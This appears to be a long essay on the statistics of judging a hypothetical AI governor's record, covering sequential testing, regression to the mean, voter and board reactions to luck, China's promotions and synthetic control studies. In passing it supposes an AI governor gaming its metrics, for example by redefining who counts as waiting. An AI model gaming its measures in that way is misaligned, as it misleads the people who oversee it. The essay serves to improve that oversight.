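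The calculations so far assume that evaluators choose a date in advance and run the test once. In practice, journalists and ministers would look at the figures every year. Checking repeatedly and stopping when the result is favourable is a form of sequential testing, and it makes false alarms more common.

If the governor has no effect and evaluators run the usual 5% test on its whole record to date each year, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14% over five years, 19% over ten and 25% over twenty. If the testing continued indefinitely, a significant result would eventually be certain. About half of these false alarms would be in the governor's favour, so it has roughly a one in ten chance of appearing significantly beneficial at some point in its first decade. If a favourable result gives it wider authority and any other result only extends its trial by a year, one lucky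 result is enough for it to gain that authority.

Early passes also exaggerate how good the governor is. With noise of 3.5 points, a five-year average has to be at least 3.1 points above the baseline to pass. If the governor's true effect is one point, evaluators who pass it after five years would be right that it is good but would overestimate its effect at least threefold.

Medical researchers often need to stop a trial early if a treatment is clearly working or doing harm, so they have developed ways to check results repeatedly while keeping the false alarm rate at 5%. One is to require stronger evidence at every check. With ten planned checks, the average has to be about 2.6 standard errors from the baseline instead of 1.96. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the longest possible trial has to be about 30% longer, although a very good governor would often pass well before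 the end. Another is to require extremely strong evidence in the early years and less towards the end, which adds only about 4% to the longest possible trial. Either way, evaluators have to commit to the schedule before they see any results.

Reliability is less vulnerable to repeated checking. After one good year it is still close to zero, so the best estimate hardly changes. If s is right, the estimate is just as good whether the evaluator chose the date years in advance or checked because the latest figures were exciting. This no longer holds if someone chooses s after seeing the record.

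### Quieter outcomes than growth

A governor does much more than try to raise growth, and judging it on other outcomes could take fewer years. The number of years needed depends on how large the noise is compared with the differences between governors. Publishing growth figures every month would barely help, because twelve months of growth add up to the year's growth and contain the same luck.

The number of years needed depends heavily on which outcome is measured. Suppose a city averages 20 murders a year. If murders happen independently of each other, chance alone gives the yearly count a standard deviation of about 4.5 (the square root of 20), or 22% of the average, and detecting a 10% reduction would take about 39 years. If the same city averages 2,000 burglaries a year, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 45, or 2% of the average, and detecting a 10% reduction would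 take less than five months.

That is too optimistic for burglary, which depends on the weather, the price of stolen goods and the number of young men in the city. If these factors add 8% of yearly variation, detecting the reduction takes a little over five years, still far less time than for murder or growth.

Evaluators could judge a governor's effect on hospital waiting times even sooner, because each year's average covers thousands of patients. If the average wait varies by 5% a year for reasons outside the governor's control, they could detect a 10% cut in about two years. Tax collection is also promising. A government directly controls how many auditors it employs, and Berry and Fowler found that state revenue was one of the few outcomes on which American governors differ. All of this assumes that evaluators know the baseline, and a lasting change such as an ageing population could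 still mislead them.

Researchers have better data on schoolteachers than on national leaders. Easterly and Pennings note that one study of teachers had 7 million observations, compared with about 7,000 in their own data on leaders. Researchers have also randomly assigned teachers to classes and confirmed that estimates of their effectiveness were about right on average, a test nobody can run on presidents.

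But these less noisy measures cover only part of a governor's job. An AI governor could shorten hospital queues by taking money from preventive care, or by changing who counts as waiting.

### Decades of data on investment funds

By the same arithmetic, it would take decades to tell skill from luck even with investment funds. Funds seem much easier to judge than governments because they report returns every month, evaluators can compare them with a market index, and there are thousands of them.

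Advisor.ca, a site for financial advisers, gives the example of a fund that beats its benchmark by two points a year, with six points of yearly noise, which is typical of American share funds. The fund would need a 36-year record before anyone could be 95% sure that it had any skill. In IFA's *paradox of skill*, the time needed in other cases ranges from 4 years for a four-point advantage with four points of noise to 256 years for a one-point advantage with eight points of noise.

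These figures assume that the fund's average return above the benchmark exactly matches its true skill, but luck would push about half of such funds below the threshold. To have an 80% chance of passing, the fund would need about 71 years rather than 36.

Kothari and Warner (2001), in *Evaluating Mutual Fund Performance*, simulated funds that resembled real ones and gave some of them an advantage. The usual performance measures had little ability to detect the advantage, even when it added three percentage points a year to a fund's return. Measures based on the shares each fund bought and sold were much better at detecting it, which suggests that an evaluator may learn more from a governor's decisions than from its results.

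Experts have even disagreed about whether any funds are skilled at all. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, examined two influential studies that used similar data. Kosowski and colleagues had found that many funds beat the market through skill, while Fama and French had found no advantage in active management. Harvey and Liu tested both methods on simulated funds whose skill they knew. Kosowski and colleagues' method falsely detected skill far too often, and Fama and French's tended to miss real skill, partly because of how it handled funds with very short records. Corrected versions of Fama and French's method gave an answer in between. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* reports that a third method also wrongly classed many funds with large advantages as having none, because its tests had too little power.

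*Fama and French Mutual Funds notes* gives enough figures to roughly estimate the reliability of real funds' records, which it expresses in standard errors. These scores had a standard deviation of 1.32, and would have had one of 1.18 if no fund had any skill. The difference between the squares implies a standard deviation of 0.60 for true skill, so about a fifth of the variance in the records came from skill. That is close to the reliability of a five-year growth record.

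Even the advantage of shares over short-term government debt can disappear for decades. On the podcast Rational Reminder, Kenneth French described a simulation he ran with Eugene Fama. They built 100,000 imaginary 20-year periods by drawing months at random from the American market between 1963 and 2016. Shares had a higher expected return than the debt by construction, but still did worse in about 8% of the periods.

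Funds may be a pessimistic comparison in one respect, because managers compete with other professionals for the same bargains, which limits how much anyone can gain. An AI governor that finds a better way to run a port isn't competing with thousands of other governors for the same improvement, so its advantage could be much larger.

### What if the AI is vastly better?

The long waits all come from assuming modest effects. Someone who expects AI governors to be far more capable than any human could fairly object that a one-point spread among presidents is no guide to the effect of an AI governor. If an AI governor added five points a year to growth in a typical democracy, evaluators would have an 80% chance of detecting it in four years. If it added ten points, one year would be enough.

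I think this objection is right about the arithmetic, and evidence from human leaders gives it some support. Of the 44 leaders who stand out in Easterly and Pennings's 2020 analysis, 16 had served five years or less. One was Hayato Ikeda, under whom Japan's income per person grew by almost 9% a year for four years in the early 1960s.

A huge change isn't always enough, though. In Chad, income per person fell by about 16% a year during Goukouni Oueddei's three years in power, but growth there is so erratic that his record still doesn't stand out. A governor's effect has to be large compared with the noise in the place it governs. Gradual effects also take longer to detect. If the five-point effect builds up by one point a year, detecting it in a typical democracy takes about eight years instead of four.

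The objection is a claim about s. If AI governors' effects varied by five points instead of one, reliability in a typical democracy would pass one half in about six months. But nobody has measured s for AI governors, and assuming a large value can make an ordinary lucky run look like proof of skill. Suppose a province beats expectations by three points a year for five years. An evaluator who believes that s is one point will credit the governor with about 0.9 points, while one who believes that it is five will credit it with 2.7. Both have seen the same record, and most of their disagreement comes from what they believed about s before the governor took office. The detection test at least doesn't require them to agree on s.

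A large effect would also settle only some of the comparisons people care about. An AI governor might do five points better than the government it replaced but only half a point better than a human government advised by the same AI. Evaluators could detect the first difference within a few years, but detecting the second would take about 384 years in a typical democracy, even with a known baseline.

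Failure can be detected as quickly as success. If an AI governor lowered its province's annual growth by five percentage points, the effect would usually be detectable after four years, but by then the economy would be about 18% smaller than it would otherwise have been. People would presumably want to step in sooner, on weaker evidence than they would demand before giving the AI more power.

A record that is too good to be luck may still be false. *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes* uses the example of Bernard Madoff, who invented returns so steady that luck could not explain them. If an AI governor reports excellent growth every year with hardly any variation, evaluators should check who compiled the figures before they conclude that it is highly skilled.

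A worldwide boom is the hardest problem for the objection, because it could produce the same pattern without any fraud. Suppose a province grew by 3% a year before it appointed an AI governor and by 8% afterwards. If advances in AI would have raised growth to 8% under any government, the governor's effect is zero. But after four years, a test against the old 3% baseline has an 80% chance of showing an effect, the same chance as if the governor had added the five points. After eight years the chance is 98%, so waiting makes the evaluators more confident in the wrong answer.

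The boom will probably raise growth more in some places than in others, so evaluators can't fully remove its effect by subtracting the growth of places with human governors. Suppose its effect on annual growth varies between places with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and these differences last. An AI governor would then have to add about 5.6 points a year for evaluators to have an 80% chance of distinguishing its effect from an uneven boom, no matter how long they waited. Places whose businesses adopt AI early may also appoint AI governors early, which would bias the comparison in the AI governors' favour.

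A vastly better governor could show its skill within a few years if it took over one province in ordinary times, while similar provinces kept their human governments and someone independent compiled the statistics. A ten-point effect would probably be detectable even during a boom. But if every province in a region appointed an AI governor in the same year, subtracting the region's average growth would remove the governors' shared effect along with the boom's, so even brilliant governors would look average.

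## What happens when leaders are kept or promoted for good luck?

Suppose 20 provinces appoint equally skilled governors for five years each. Growth varies by 3.5 points a year for reasons outside their control, as in a typical democracy, so each five-year average has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve tends to lie almost 1.9 standard errors above the middle. The best record therefore tends to beat the average by about 2.9 points a year through luck alone, enough to make that province's economy about 15% larger after five years than average growth would have made it.

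If officials promote a governor that came first by luck, they should expect its next term to be average. The governor won't have got any worse, but its luck won't carry over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

AI governors could be exactly equal, unlike human ones. If 20 provinces all run the same model, differences in their records will be almost entirely due to luck. When governors do differ, choosing the one with the best record helps, but less than the record suggests. If true effects have a standard deviation of one point and the best of 20 records is about 3.5 points above average, the governor who holds it will really be about one point better than average.

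Requiring several good terms in a row protects against luck less than it seems to. If a handover has four stages and a governor passes each by beating the average, an average governor has a one in 16 chance of passing all four by luck. With 20 such governors, there is a 72% chance that at least one will do it.

Officials can guard against mistaking luck for skill by using a governor's first term to decide whether to keep it, and only later terms to grade it. Results from the second term are as noisy as those from any other five years, but officials didn't keep the governor because of them.

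### Voters, oil and sharks

Voters often keep leaders for results those leaders didn't cause. American state governors have no control over the world price of oil, so Wolfers (2002), in *Are Voters Rational?*, used it to test whether voters reward luck. Voters in oil-producing states tended to re-elect their governors when the price rose and remove them when it fell. Leigh and Wolfers (2002), in *Oil prices may make US voters swing*, looked at every governor's race since the Second World War and described the opposite pattern in manufacturing states, where expensive oil brings recession and governors lose their jobs.

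The same research shows that voters made some allowance for luck. On average, they didn't punish governors for national downturns, apparently because they compared their state's economy with the country's. But this comparison is misleading in states whose economies swing more than the country's. If a national boom adds two points to growth in the average state and three points in one state, voters who subtract the national figure still credit that state's governor with a point of growth that came from the boom. Wolfers found that voters in such states consistently re-elected governors during national booms and voted them out during recessions.

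*Reversal of Fortune for Political Incumbents* (Arezki, Djankov and colleagues, 2021) also found, using data on 198 elections in 48 democracies, that rising oil prices reduced national incumbents' chances of re-election in developed countries that import oil. But Ebeid and Rodden (2006), in *Economic Geography and Economic Voting*, proposed that voters are not so easily misled and judge governors on the economy only where state policy could plausibly affect it.

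The most famous example of voters punishing a leader for bad luck, the New Jersey shark attacks of summer 1916, is also the weakest. Sharks killed four people that summer, and holidaymakers deserted the shore, leaving resorts with 75% of their rooms empty in high season. In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) defend their earlier finding that this reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share by about three percentage points in the four affected counties. They had compared those counties with the rest of the state, adjusting for how each county had voted in 1912.

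For *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2016) collected data on all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. They estimated that an attack reduced the vote share of the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. Achen and Bartels replied that they had never expected a typical shark attack to matter, and that the 1916 attacks mattered because they ruined local businesses and people explicitly blamed Wilson. This reply is reasonable, but it means the shark argument depends on one election.

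It also doesn't answer Fowler and Hall's other objection. They ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there can't be one. They compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 state results from presidential elections without shark attacks. A sound test would find a significant difference in about 5% of cases, but theirs found one in 27%, and in 32% the difference was as large as New Jersey's. Coastal counties have a lot in common, so they often swing together. Achen and Bartels say this shows only that many things influence elections, and that nobody has identified what else moved the shore counties in 1916. But if gaps this large are common without sharks, the 1916 gap is weak evidence that sharks caused it. Achen and Bartels have broader evidence that voters usually punished incumbents after droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century.

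An evaluator could make the same mistake with AI governors. If four neighbouring provinces appoint them and all four prosper, the evaluator might count four separate successes, even though the same piece of luck may explain them all.

### When a shock reveals something

Voters who respond to a disaster may be acting reasonably. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) gives the example of a hurricane. The incumbent isn't to blame for the storm, but the damage depends partly on how well the government maintained its infrastructure and prepared for emergencies.

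Suppose two-thirds of incumbents are competent, compared with half of challengers, and only a hurricane reveals which incumbents are competent. Without a hurricane, voters re-elect every incumbent. After one, they re-elect only the competent two-thirds. A researcher would find that hurricanes reduce the re-election rate from 100% to 67%, even though every voter behaved rationally.

In Ashworth and colleagues' model of this idea, voters should ignore the disaster only if it does the same harm under a good leader as under a bad one. They can then add the lost output back and judge the leader on the result. If the disaster does more harm under a bad leader, voters learn more about the leader they have, and if it makes good and bad leaders harder to tell apart, they learn less. Extra information tends to hurt an incumbent whom voters already prefer, because a surprise can only reduce that support,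 and to help one they were about to remove.

This argument weakens the claim that voters are irrational, but shocks still change who governs. It also gives evaluators a reason to look at how an AI governor handled a shock before they adjust its record for the shock, since they might learn more about the governor from one flood than from five calm years.

### Company boards

Boards of directors also reward luck, even though they have more time and better information than voters. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Bertrand and Mullainathan separated the part of company performance they could predict from outside events, such as changes in the oil price, from the rest. Chief executives' pay rose about as much for a dollar of profit due to these events as for any other dollar, although companies with a large shareholder on the board rewarded luck less. Pay for luck seems to have declined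 in the United States after about 2006, as companies had to disclose more about how they set pay.

Companies may sometimes reward luck deliberately. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* argues that because many bonuses are at the board's discretion, paying for luck can make sense if a company finds it easier to keep its promises about pay in good times. That would justify sharing a windfall with a chief executive, but it wouldn't justify giving them a bigger job, which companies also do. Amore and Schwenen found in *The Value of Luck in the Labor Market for CEOs* that luck at one company helped chief executives move to another, where they were more likely to become chairman as well and earned more than others in the industry.

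### Judging a governor against its peers

The usual remedy is relative performance evaluation, which means judging a governor against others who faced the same shock. The voters in Wolfers's study did a rough version of this when they compared their state with the country.

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström considered an employer who sees the result of someone's work but not the work itself. He concluded that pay should depend on an additional signal if, and only if, it carries information about what the person did that the result doesn't already contain. A signal without that information would only add luck to the evaluation. A neighbouring province's growth qualifies even though the governor has no influence on it, because it helps the evaluator work out how much of the governor's own result came from a shared boom.

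Holmström's logic about motivating people also applies to a staged handover, which is mainly about selecting a governor, because motivation and selection both depend on inferring what someone contributed.

To see how much a comparison helps, divide a province's growth into the governor's effect, a shock common to all provinces and local noise. Let c be the standard deviation of the common shock, u the standard deviation of the local noise in each province, and n the number of peers. If typical governors run the peers, the evaluator should subtract this share of the peers' unexpected growth:

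share = c² / (c² + u²/n)

The share is less than one because the peers also have local luck, and subtracting all of their growth would bring all of that luck into the comparison. Here is how long evaluators would need for an 80% chance of detecting a governor effect of two points a year, if the standard deviation is three points for the common shock and two points for local noise.

| Method | Remaining yearly noise | Years needed |
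|---|---|---|
| Province's own growth only | 3.6 points | 25 |
| Subtract all of one peer's unexpected growth | 2.8 points | 16 |
| Subtract 69% of one peer's | 2.6 points | 13 |
| Subtract 96% of the average of ten peers' | 2.1 points | 9 |

Comparing against ten good peers cuts the wait by about two-thirds. But subtracting all of a single peer's growth nearly doubles the wait if the common shock has a standard deviation of only one point and local noise has a standard deviation of three.

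The formula also assumes that the shock hits every province equally hard. When it doesn't, evaluators have to estimate how strongly each province usually responds, which Wolfers's voters failed to do. A governor can also make itself look better than its neighbours by reducing their growth. If it uses tax breaks to lure a factory from a neighbouring province, its own growth rises and the benchmark falls.

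### China's promotion tournament

China may have come closer than any other country to promoting governors by their results. According to a popular theory, which Wiebe describes in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), officials at the same level compete for promotion by trying to deliver the fastest growth, and this competition helps explain nearly three decades of rapid growth. The system resembles a staged handover, since a successful official might run a county, then a city, then a province.

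*Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) found that top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted, and less likely to lose their jobs, if their economic performance was better. Yao and Zhang learned in interviews in 2011 that some city and county governments made competition explicit by keeping scoreboards of their subordinates, in some cases updated every month (*Subnational Leaders and Economic Growth*, 2011). One county said it would remove any leader who came last twice in a row.

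Other researchers doubt that officials were promoted for growth. Yao and Zhang report that Opper and Brehm (2007) found political connections predicted the promotion of provincial leaders and growth did not. In *Essays in Chinese political economy*, Wiebe found no evidence that the party promoted leaders of prefectures, the level below provinces, for growth. Yao and Zhang also suggest how Li and Zhou's result could arise without any reward for skill. Almost every member of the party's top committee had worked in Beijing, Shanghai or one of a few advanced provinces. These places enjoyed favourable economic policies at various times, so an official sent there was likely to have both a good growth record and a promotion.

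Yao and Zhang tried to separate the effects of officials from the effects of the cities they ran. They collected data on 1,671 mayors and party secretaries in 241 cities from 1994 to 2008, of whom 246 had served in more than one city. Those 246 make it possible to compare officials who never moved.

Suppose City 1 grows by 12% a year under Official A, who is then transferred to City 2, which grows by 9%. The difference suggests that conditions in City 1 add three percentage points to growth compared with those in City 2. If Official B achieves 11% in City 1 and Official C achieves 10% in City 2, C did better, because C beat A by a point in the same city while B fell a point short. A chain of such transfers connected 558 officials in 85 cities, so Yao and Zhang could rank all of them on one scale.

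Between 2001 and 2008, officials near the top of this ranking were more likely to be promoted. When Yao and Zhang compared officials at the end of each posting, the highest-ranked was about 30 percentage points more likely to be promoted than the lowest-ranked. Raw growth had no detectable effect on promotion. If this is right, the party was looking beyond raw growth, and regularly moving officials between cities may have helped it do so.

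The ranking is less reliable. Differences between officials explain 27% of the variation in growth, but with so many officials and so few years for each, chance alone would produce about 20%. Each growth figure also appears twice, once for the mayor and once for the party secretary, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. When Yao and Zhang treated each mayor and party secretary as a pair, they could not distinguish the mayors from one another, and differences among party secretaries were significant only at the 10% level. The link with promotion was much weaker in yearly data and disappeared when they compared whole careers.

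Yao and Zhang also ran a shuffling test, but Berry and Fowler point out that it shuffled single years rather than whole terms. Since good years cluster, such a test is likely to show leader effects even where none exist. A follow-up paper, *Competence versus Incentive in Political Selection* (Xi, Yao and Zhang, 2015), estimates that growth was 14 percentage points faster under an official at the 75th percentile of competence than under one at the 25th. National leaders seem to differ by only a point or two, so this estimate is far too large to believe, and it suggests that much of the measured competence is something else.

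A footnote in Yao and Zhang's paper may be more useful than the ranking to someone designing a handover. Among officials who moved, the correlation between growth in their first city and growth in their last was only 0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At face value, this means that an official whose first city grew five points faster than usual could expect the last to beat the usual rate by about half a point. Some of the gap reflects differences between cities and years, but raw growth in the first city was a poor predictor of raw growth in the last.

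Postings were also short, with a median of three years. Even if Chinese cities were as steady as a typical democracy and officials differed by one point, a three-year record would have a reliability of about 0.2. Officials could distort the figures as well. *The Limits of Meritocracy* reports that mayors' own accounts of how well they enforced the one-child policy predicted their promotion, but a measure they couldn't manipulate did not.

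A staged handover could use the same kind of rotation, but more slowly. If an AI governor does well in one province, officials could move it to another of the same size before giving it a larger one. Its luck would be different there, so a second success would be much better evidence of skill than the first.

### The records that survive

Removing governors after bad results distorts the records of those who remain. If voters in the earlier example, where all governors have identical skill, dismiss everyone whose first five years fall below average, the survivors' first-term records will be about 1.2 points a year above average. They will have ordinary luck in their second terms, so over ten years they will average about 0.6 points above. The dismissed governors' records will be 1.2 points below. Someone comparing the two groups may conclude, wrongly in this case, that long-serving governors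 have better records because experience improves government or because voters are good at spotting talent.

Dismissing a government after bad results also makes its successor look better than it is. If a province replaces its government only after a term in the worst quarter of results, growth in that term will be about two points a year below normal through luck alone. Growth will probably then return to normal, and the new governor will seem to have added two points even if it had no effect. Governments in trouble may well be the most willing to try an AI governor, so this could be the most common way for one to earn an undeserved reputation. Evaluators can reduce the error by comparing the AI's results with the province's results under several earlier governments, rather than with the bad term that led to its appointment.

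The effect of keeping lucky leaders depends on how evaluators analyze the record. Easterly and Pennings confirmed that national leaders are more likely to lose office when growth is low, but adding this tendency to their simulations did not make their estimates of individual leaders less accurate. Their method pulls estimates based on short records strongly toward the average, so it gives little weight to one bad term. Berry and Fowler also found that this kind of turnover made little difference to their test in the settings they simulated.

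But both methods use the records of leaders who failed as well as those who survived. If a developer tries its AI in 20 towns, closes the ten pilots with the worst results and publishes only the rest, nobody can calculate the right amount of shrinkage from the published records. Officials would have to require developers to register every pilot before it begins and report on all of them.

### Promoting a lucky AI or rejecting a good one

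Evaluators can mistakenly promote an AI governor that was only lucky, or reject one that would have governed better than the alternative. Requiring stronger evidence makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely, so the right standard depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

Let p be the probability that the AI is better than the alternative. Let B be the loss from rejecting it if it is better, and C the loss from promoting it if it is worse. Promotion is the better choice when the expected loss from rejecting the AI, pB, exceeds the expected loss from promoting it, (1 − p)C. Rearranging gives:

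p > C / (B + C)

If the mistakes are equally harmful, a probability just over 50% is enough. If promoting a bad governor is nine times as harmful as the other mistake, the probability has to be above 90%. The table converts these probabilities into growth records, assuming that the alternative is a typical governor, that governors differ by one point and that yearly noise is 3.5 points.

| Cost of promoting a bad governor ÷ cost of rejecting a good one | Probability required | Lead needed over 5 years | Lead needed over 20 years |
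|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Any | Any |
| 9 | 90% | 3.7 points a year | 1.3 points a year |
| 99 | 99% | 6.8 points a year | 2.3 points a year |

Only about one governor in 45 would achieve a five-year lead of 3.7 points. A province that required that lead would turn away about 96% of the governors who really were better than typical. That may still be the right policy, but rejecting an AI that would have added one point to growth each year would leave the economy about 10% smaller after a decade than it could have been.

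People are more likely to notice when officials promote a lucky governor than when they reject a good one. A promoted governor keeps producing results, so everyone can see its performance fall back to average, but a rejected governor produces no further results that could reveal the mistake. Officials who learn from the mistakes they can see will therefore tend to become too cautious, unless they let some rejected governors continue on a small scale.

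During a handover, wrongly promoting the AI becomes more harmful relative to wrongly rejecting it, as the AI's powers grow and become harder to take back. Officials could then extend the trial at the same level of authority instead of promoting or rejecting the AI. This would delay the decision somewhat, but it would give them a new term to judge that nobody had picked for its good luck.

For powers that people could never take back, the loss from a bad choice has no obvious upper limit, and neither does the lead the formula would require.

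## Can comparison with other places supply the missing counterfactual?

Evaluators can subtract a neighbour's unexpected growth only if they know what growth to expect. Difference-in-differences avoids guessing by using each place's own past results as the baseline. If one province appoints an AI governor and its neighbour keeps a human government, the method needs only four numbers, the average results in each place before and after the appointment.

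| | Growth before | Growth after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-governed province | 2% | 4% | +2 points |
| Neighbouring province | 3% | 4% | +1 point |

If the neighbour's extra point came from a recovery that would have helped both provinces equally, the AI-governed province would have grown by 3% without its new governor, so the governor's effect is one point a year.

The method allows for the neighbour having grown faster to begin with, but it assumes that growth would have changed by the same amount in both places if neither had appointed an AI. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check it directly, because nobody can observe how the province would have grown without the AI. Evaluators can only check whether growth in the two provinces moved together in the past. If one exports copper and the other has factories that buy it, a jump in the copper price will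 push their growth in opposite directions, and the difference will look like the governor's effect.

The result can also depend heavily on the choice of neighbour. California began a large tobacco control programme in 1988, and *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy*, a tutorial, compares several estimates of its effect. Annual cigarette sales per person were 27 packs lower after the programme than before. The estimated part of that drop due to the programme is only 5.7 packs using difference-in-differences with Nevada as the neighbour, but 18.9 packs when California is compared with a weighted average of several states.

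### Building a synthetic province

That weighted average is a synthetic control, a blend of untreated places that matches the treated place before the change and serves as its counterfactual. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, a guide by one of the economists who developed the method, explains how to build one. For an AI-governed province, the steps would be:

1. Choose the comparison places, known as the donor pool. They should resemble the province and have no AI governor, and its policies should not affect them. Evaluators should also leave out any place that had a large shock of its own, such as a civil war.
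2. Choose what to match. This normally includes the outcome itself in earlier years, along with things that help predict it, such as investment and schooling.
3. Find the weights that bring the blend as close as possible to the province before the AI took office. No weight can be negative, and they must add up to one.
4. Apply the same weights to the comparison places' later results. The difference between the province and the blend is the estimated governor effect.

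In step 3, "as close as possible" means minimising this sum over all the characteristics:

sum of v × (province's value − blend's value)²

Here, v is larger for characteristics that predict the outcome better.

Suppose the province has an income of $30,000 per person and gets 25% of its output from manufacturing. Place A has an income of $40,000 and a manufacturing share of 15%, and Place B has $25,000 and 30%. A blend of one-third A and two-thirds B matches the province exactly on both measures, though neither place is much like it alone. Five years after the AI takes office, income has risen to $44,000 in A and $28,000 in B, so the blend's income is about $33,300. If the province has reached $35,000, it is about 5% richer than its synthetic version.

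A blend that follows the province through many years of booms and recessions is more credible than one that matches it on only two characteristics, because places that respond to events in the same way probably have similar economies, even in respects that nobody measured. *From DiD to SDID*, a tutorial on the cost of Brexit, describes a blend of other rich countries that had to track the United Kingdom for 86 quarters before the 2016 referendum. With only a few years of history and a large donor pool, evaluators could find a blend that fits almost any record by luck, and it would be of little use for predicting later years.

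### Placebo tests

Even a good blend will eventually drift away from the real province, because chance events affect the two differently. To judge whether a gap is unusually large, evaluators can run placebo tests. They pretend that each comparison place appointed an AI governor in the same year, build a blend for it from the others, and measure the gap that follows. These gaps show how far places drift from their blends without an AI governor.

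Some places are hard to match even before the change, so researchers usually divide each place's typical gap after the change by its typical gap before. A p-value is normally the chance of a result at least this extreme if the change had no effect. Here it is the share of all places, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated place's.

With 19 comparison places, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20. A province that ranked first would only just reach the usual 5% threshold, however large its growth. Evaluators could lower this minimum by adding more places, but Abadie warns that adding unsuitable ones is likely to cause bias.

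A governor could easily have a real effect without its province ranking first. Suppose an AI adds two points to annual growth for five years, and the yearly noise is 2.6 points, the figure for established democracies after removing regional booms. If evaluators rank 20 provinces by the size of their average gap in growth, in either direction, the AI's province will come first only about 35% of the time. If they decide in advance to count only gaps in the governor's favour, the chance rises to about 46%.

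The p-value also has its usual meaning only if chance decided which place got the change. Abadie points out that for an event such as German reunification, it is hard even to say what the placebo would be, because a comparison country such as France had no other state to reunify with.

### The cost of German reunification

When West Germany united with East Germany in 1990, its output per person was about three times the East's. *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2011) estimated the economic cost to West Germany. The final version, published in 2015, used a synthetic West Germany, a weighted average of Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%). Average output per person in the 1980s was $15,809 in the real West Germany and $15,802 in the synthetic one.

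The real West Germany and its synthetic counterpart stayed close for about two years after reunification, and then the real one fell behind. *Synthetic Controls with spillover effects* (2024) reports a published estimate of an average loss of about $1,600 per person a year between 1990 and 2003, or 8%. According to *The Bayesian Synthetic Control* (2019), West German output per person would have been 12% higher by 2003 without reunification.

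The result passed some demanding checks. When Abadie and colleagues pretended that reunification had happened in 1980, no gap appeared until around 1990. West Germany also had the highest ratio of the 17 countries in the placebo test. But ranking first gives a p-value of 5.9%, the lowest possible with 17 countries, so the test could not have reached the 5% threshold however large the effect was.

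Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, objects that the donor pool left out countries that did badly in the 1990s, which could exaggerate Germany's loss. The 2011 draft excluded Finland and Sweden because of their financial crises but reported that they would have received no weight anyway, which partly answers the objection.

Francis also noticed that the study's figures were not adjusted for inflation, although it described them as constant 2002 dollars. In *Erratum*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025) accepted the correction and said that the percentage effects were unchanged. In their *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* (2025), they adjusted every country's figures with the same American price index and got almost the same blend. West Germany still ranked first, but its ratio was several times smaller.

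This doesn't answer Francis's further objection that the choice of reference year for prices changes how fast countries appear to grow relative to each other. Francis reran the study with each year from 1960 to 2003 as the reference, and only 8 of the 44 versions had a p-value below 10%. A single price index can't test for this problem because it scales every country's figures the same way.

The size of the loss also depends on the comparison countries. *Robust PCA Synthetic Control* (2021) reports that the gap almost closes without the United States in the donor pool. Austria is a problem for a different reason: it is West Germany's neighbour, so reunification may have affected its economy too. Removing Austria makes the blend fit much worse, so *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) keeps it and estimates the effect on both countries together. When *Synthetic Controls with spillover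 effects* allows for such effects, its estimate of the average loss rises from 8% to 9.8%.

Two studies that measured the uncertainty differently found weaker evidence of any loss. *The Synthetic Control Method with Nonlinear Outcomes* (2023) estimated a gap of more than $4,000 per person by 2003 but could not rule out zero effect in any single period. *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods* (2019) found that actual growth mostly stayed within the blend's uncertainty range.

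Still, nearly all of these estimates point to a loss, and synthetic control seems to improve on the simpler method. *Forecasting Algorithms for Causal Inference with Panel Data* (2022) reports that a close relative of difference-in-differences shows West Germany gaining from reunification. Abadie explains that such a comparison is unreliable here because West Germany and the average of the other countries were not moving in parallel even before 1990. But evaluators of an AI governor should expect similar arguments over their own results, and they will probably have fewer than 30 years of good data to match and a much smaller change to detect.

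### Venezuela under Chávez

Researchers have also used synthetic control to judge individual leaders. *The economic consequences of Hugo Chavez* (Grier and Maynard, 2016) compares Venezuela under Chávez, president from 1999 to 2013, with a blend of similar countries. Venezuelan income per person fell sharply relative to the blend. A commentary from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, puts the shortfall at more than $3,500 per person after five years and says it never shrank below $2,500, even during the oil boom that followed.

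Poverty, health and inequality all improved in Venezuela under Chávez, and anyone comparing only before and after would have credited him with the progress. Grier and Maynard could not, because all three also improved in the blends of other countries they used for comparison.

Absher, Grier and Grier (2018), in *The Economic & Social Consequences of Left-Populist Regimes in Latin America*, repeated the analysis with newer data and found Venezuela about 30% poorer than the synthetic Venezuela. That is close to the earlier estimate, although the two studies combined different countries. The 2018 version was 44% Nigeria and 21% Norway, with smaller shares of El Salvador, Peru and Saudi Arabia, while the earlier study had used Iran and Canada in place of Nigeria and Norway.

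Two different blends gave similar answers, which is reassuring. But no real country is halfway between Nigeria and Norway, and there is little reason to think one would respond to an oil boom as Venezuela would. Abadie warns that a blend can match a country's statistics by averaging places that are nothing like it. This blend didn't match Venezuela's statistics especially well either. Its typical error before Chávez took office was $937 per person, compared with about $100 for a blend built to match Bolivia.

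Absher and colleagues also applied the method to three other left-populist governments. Bolivia under Evo Morales grew fastest of the four but fell furthest behind its blend. Ecuador under Rafael Correa kept pace with its blend, so Correa's government made no visible difference to income. In the published version, *The economic consequences of durable left-populist regimes in Latin America* (2020), the four countries ended up on average more than 20% poorer than their blends.

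### What the gap includes

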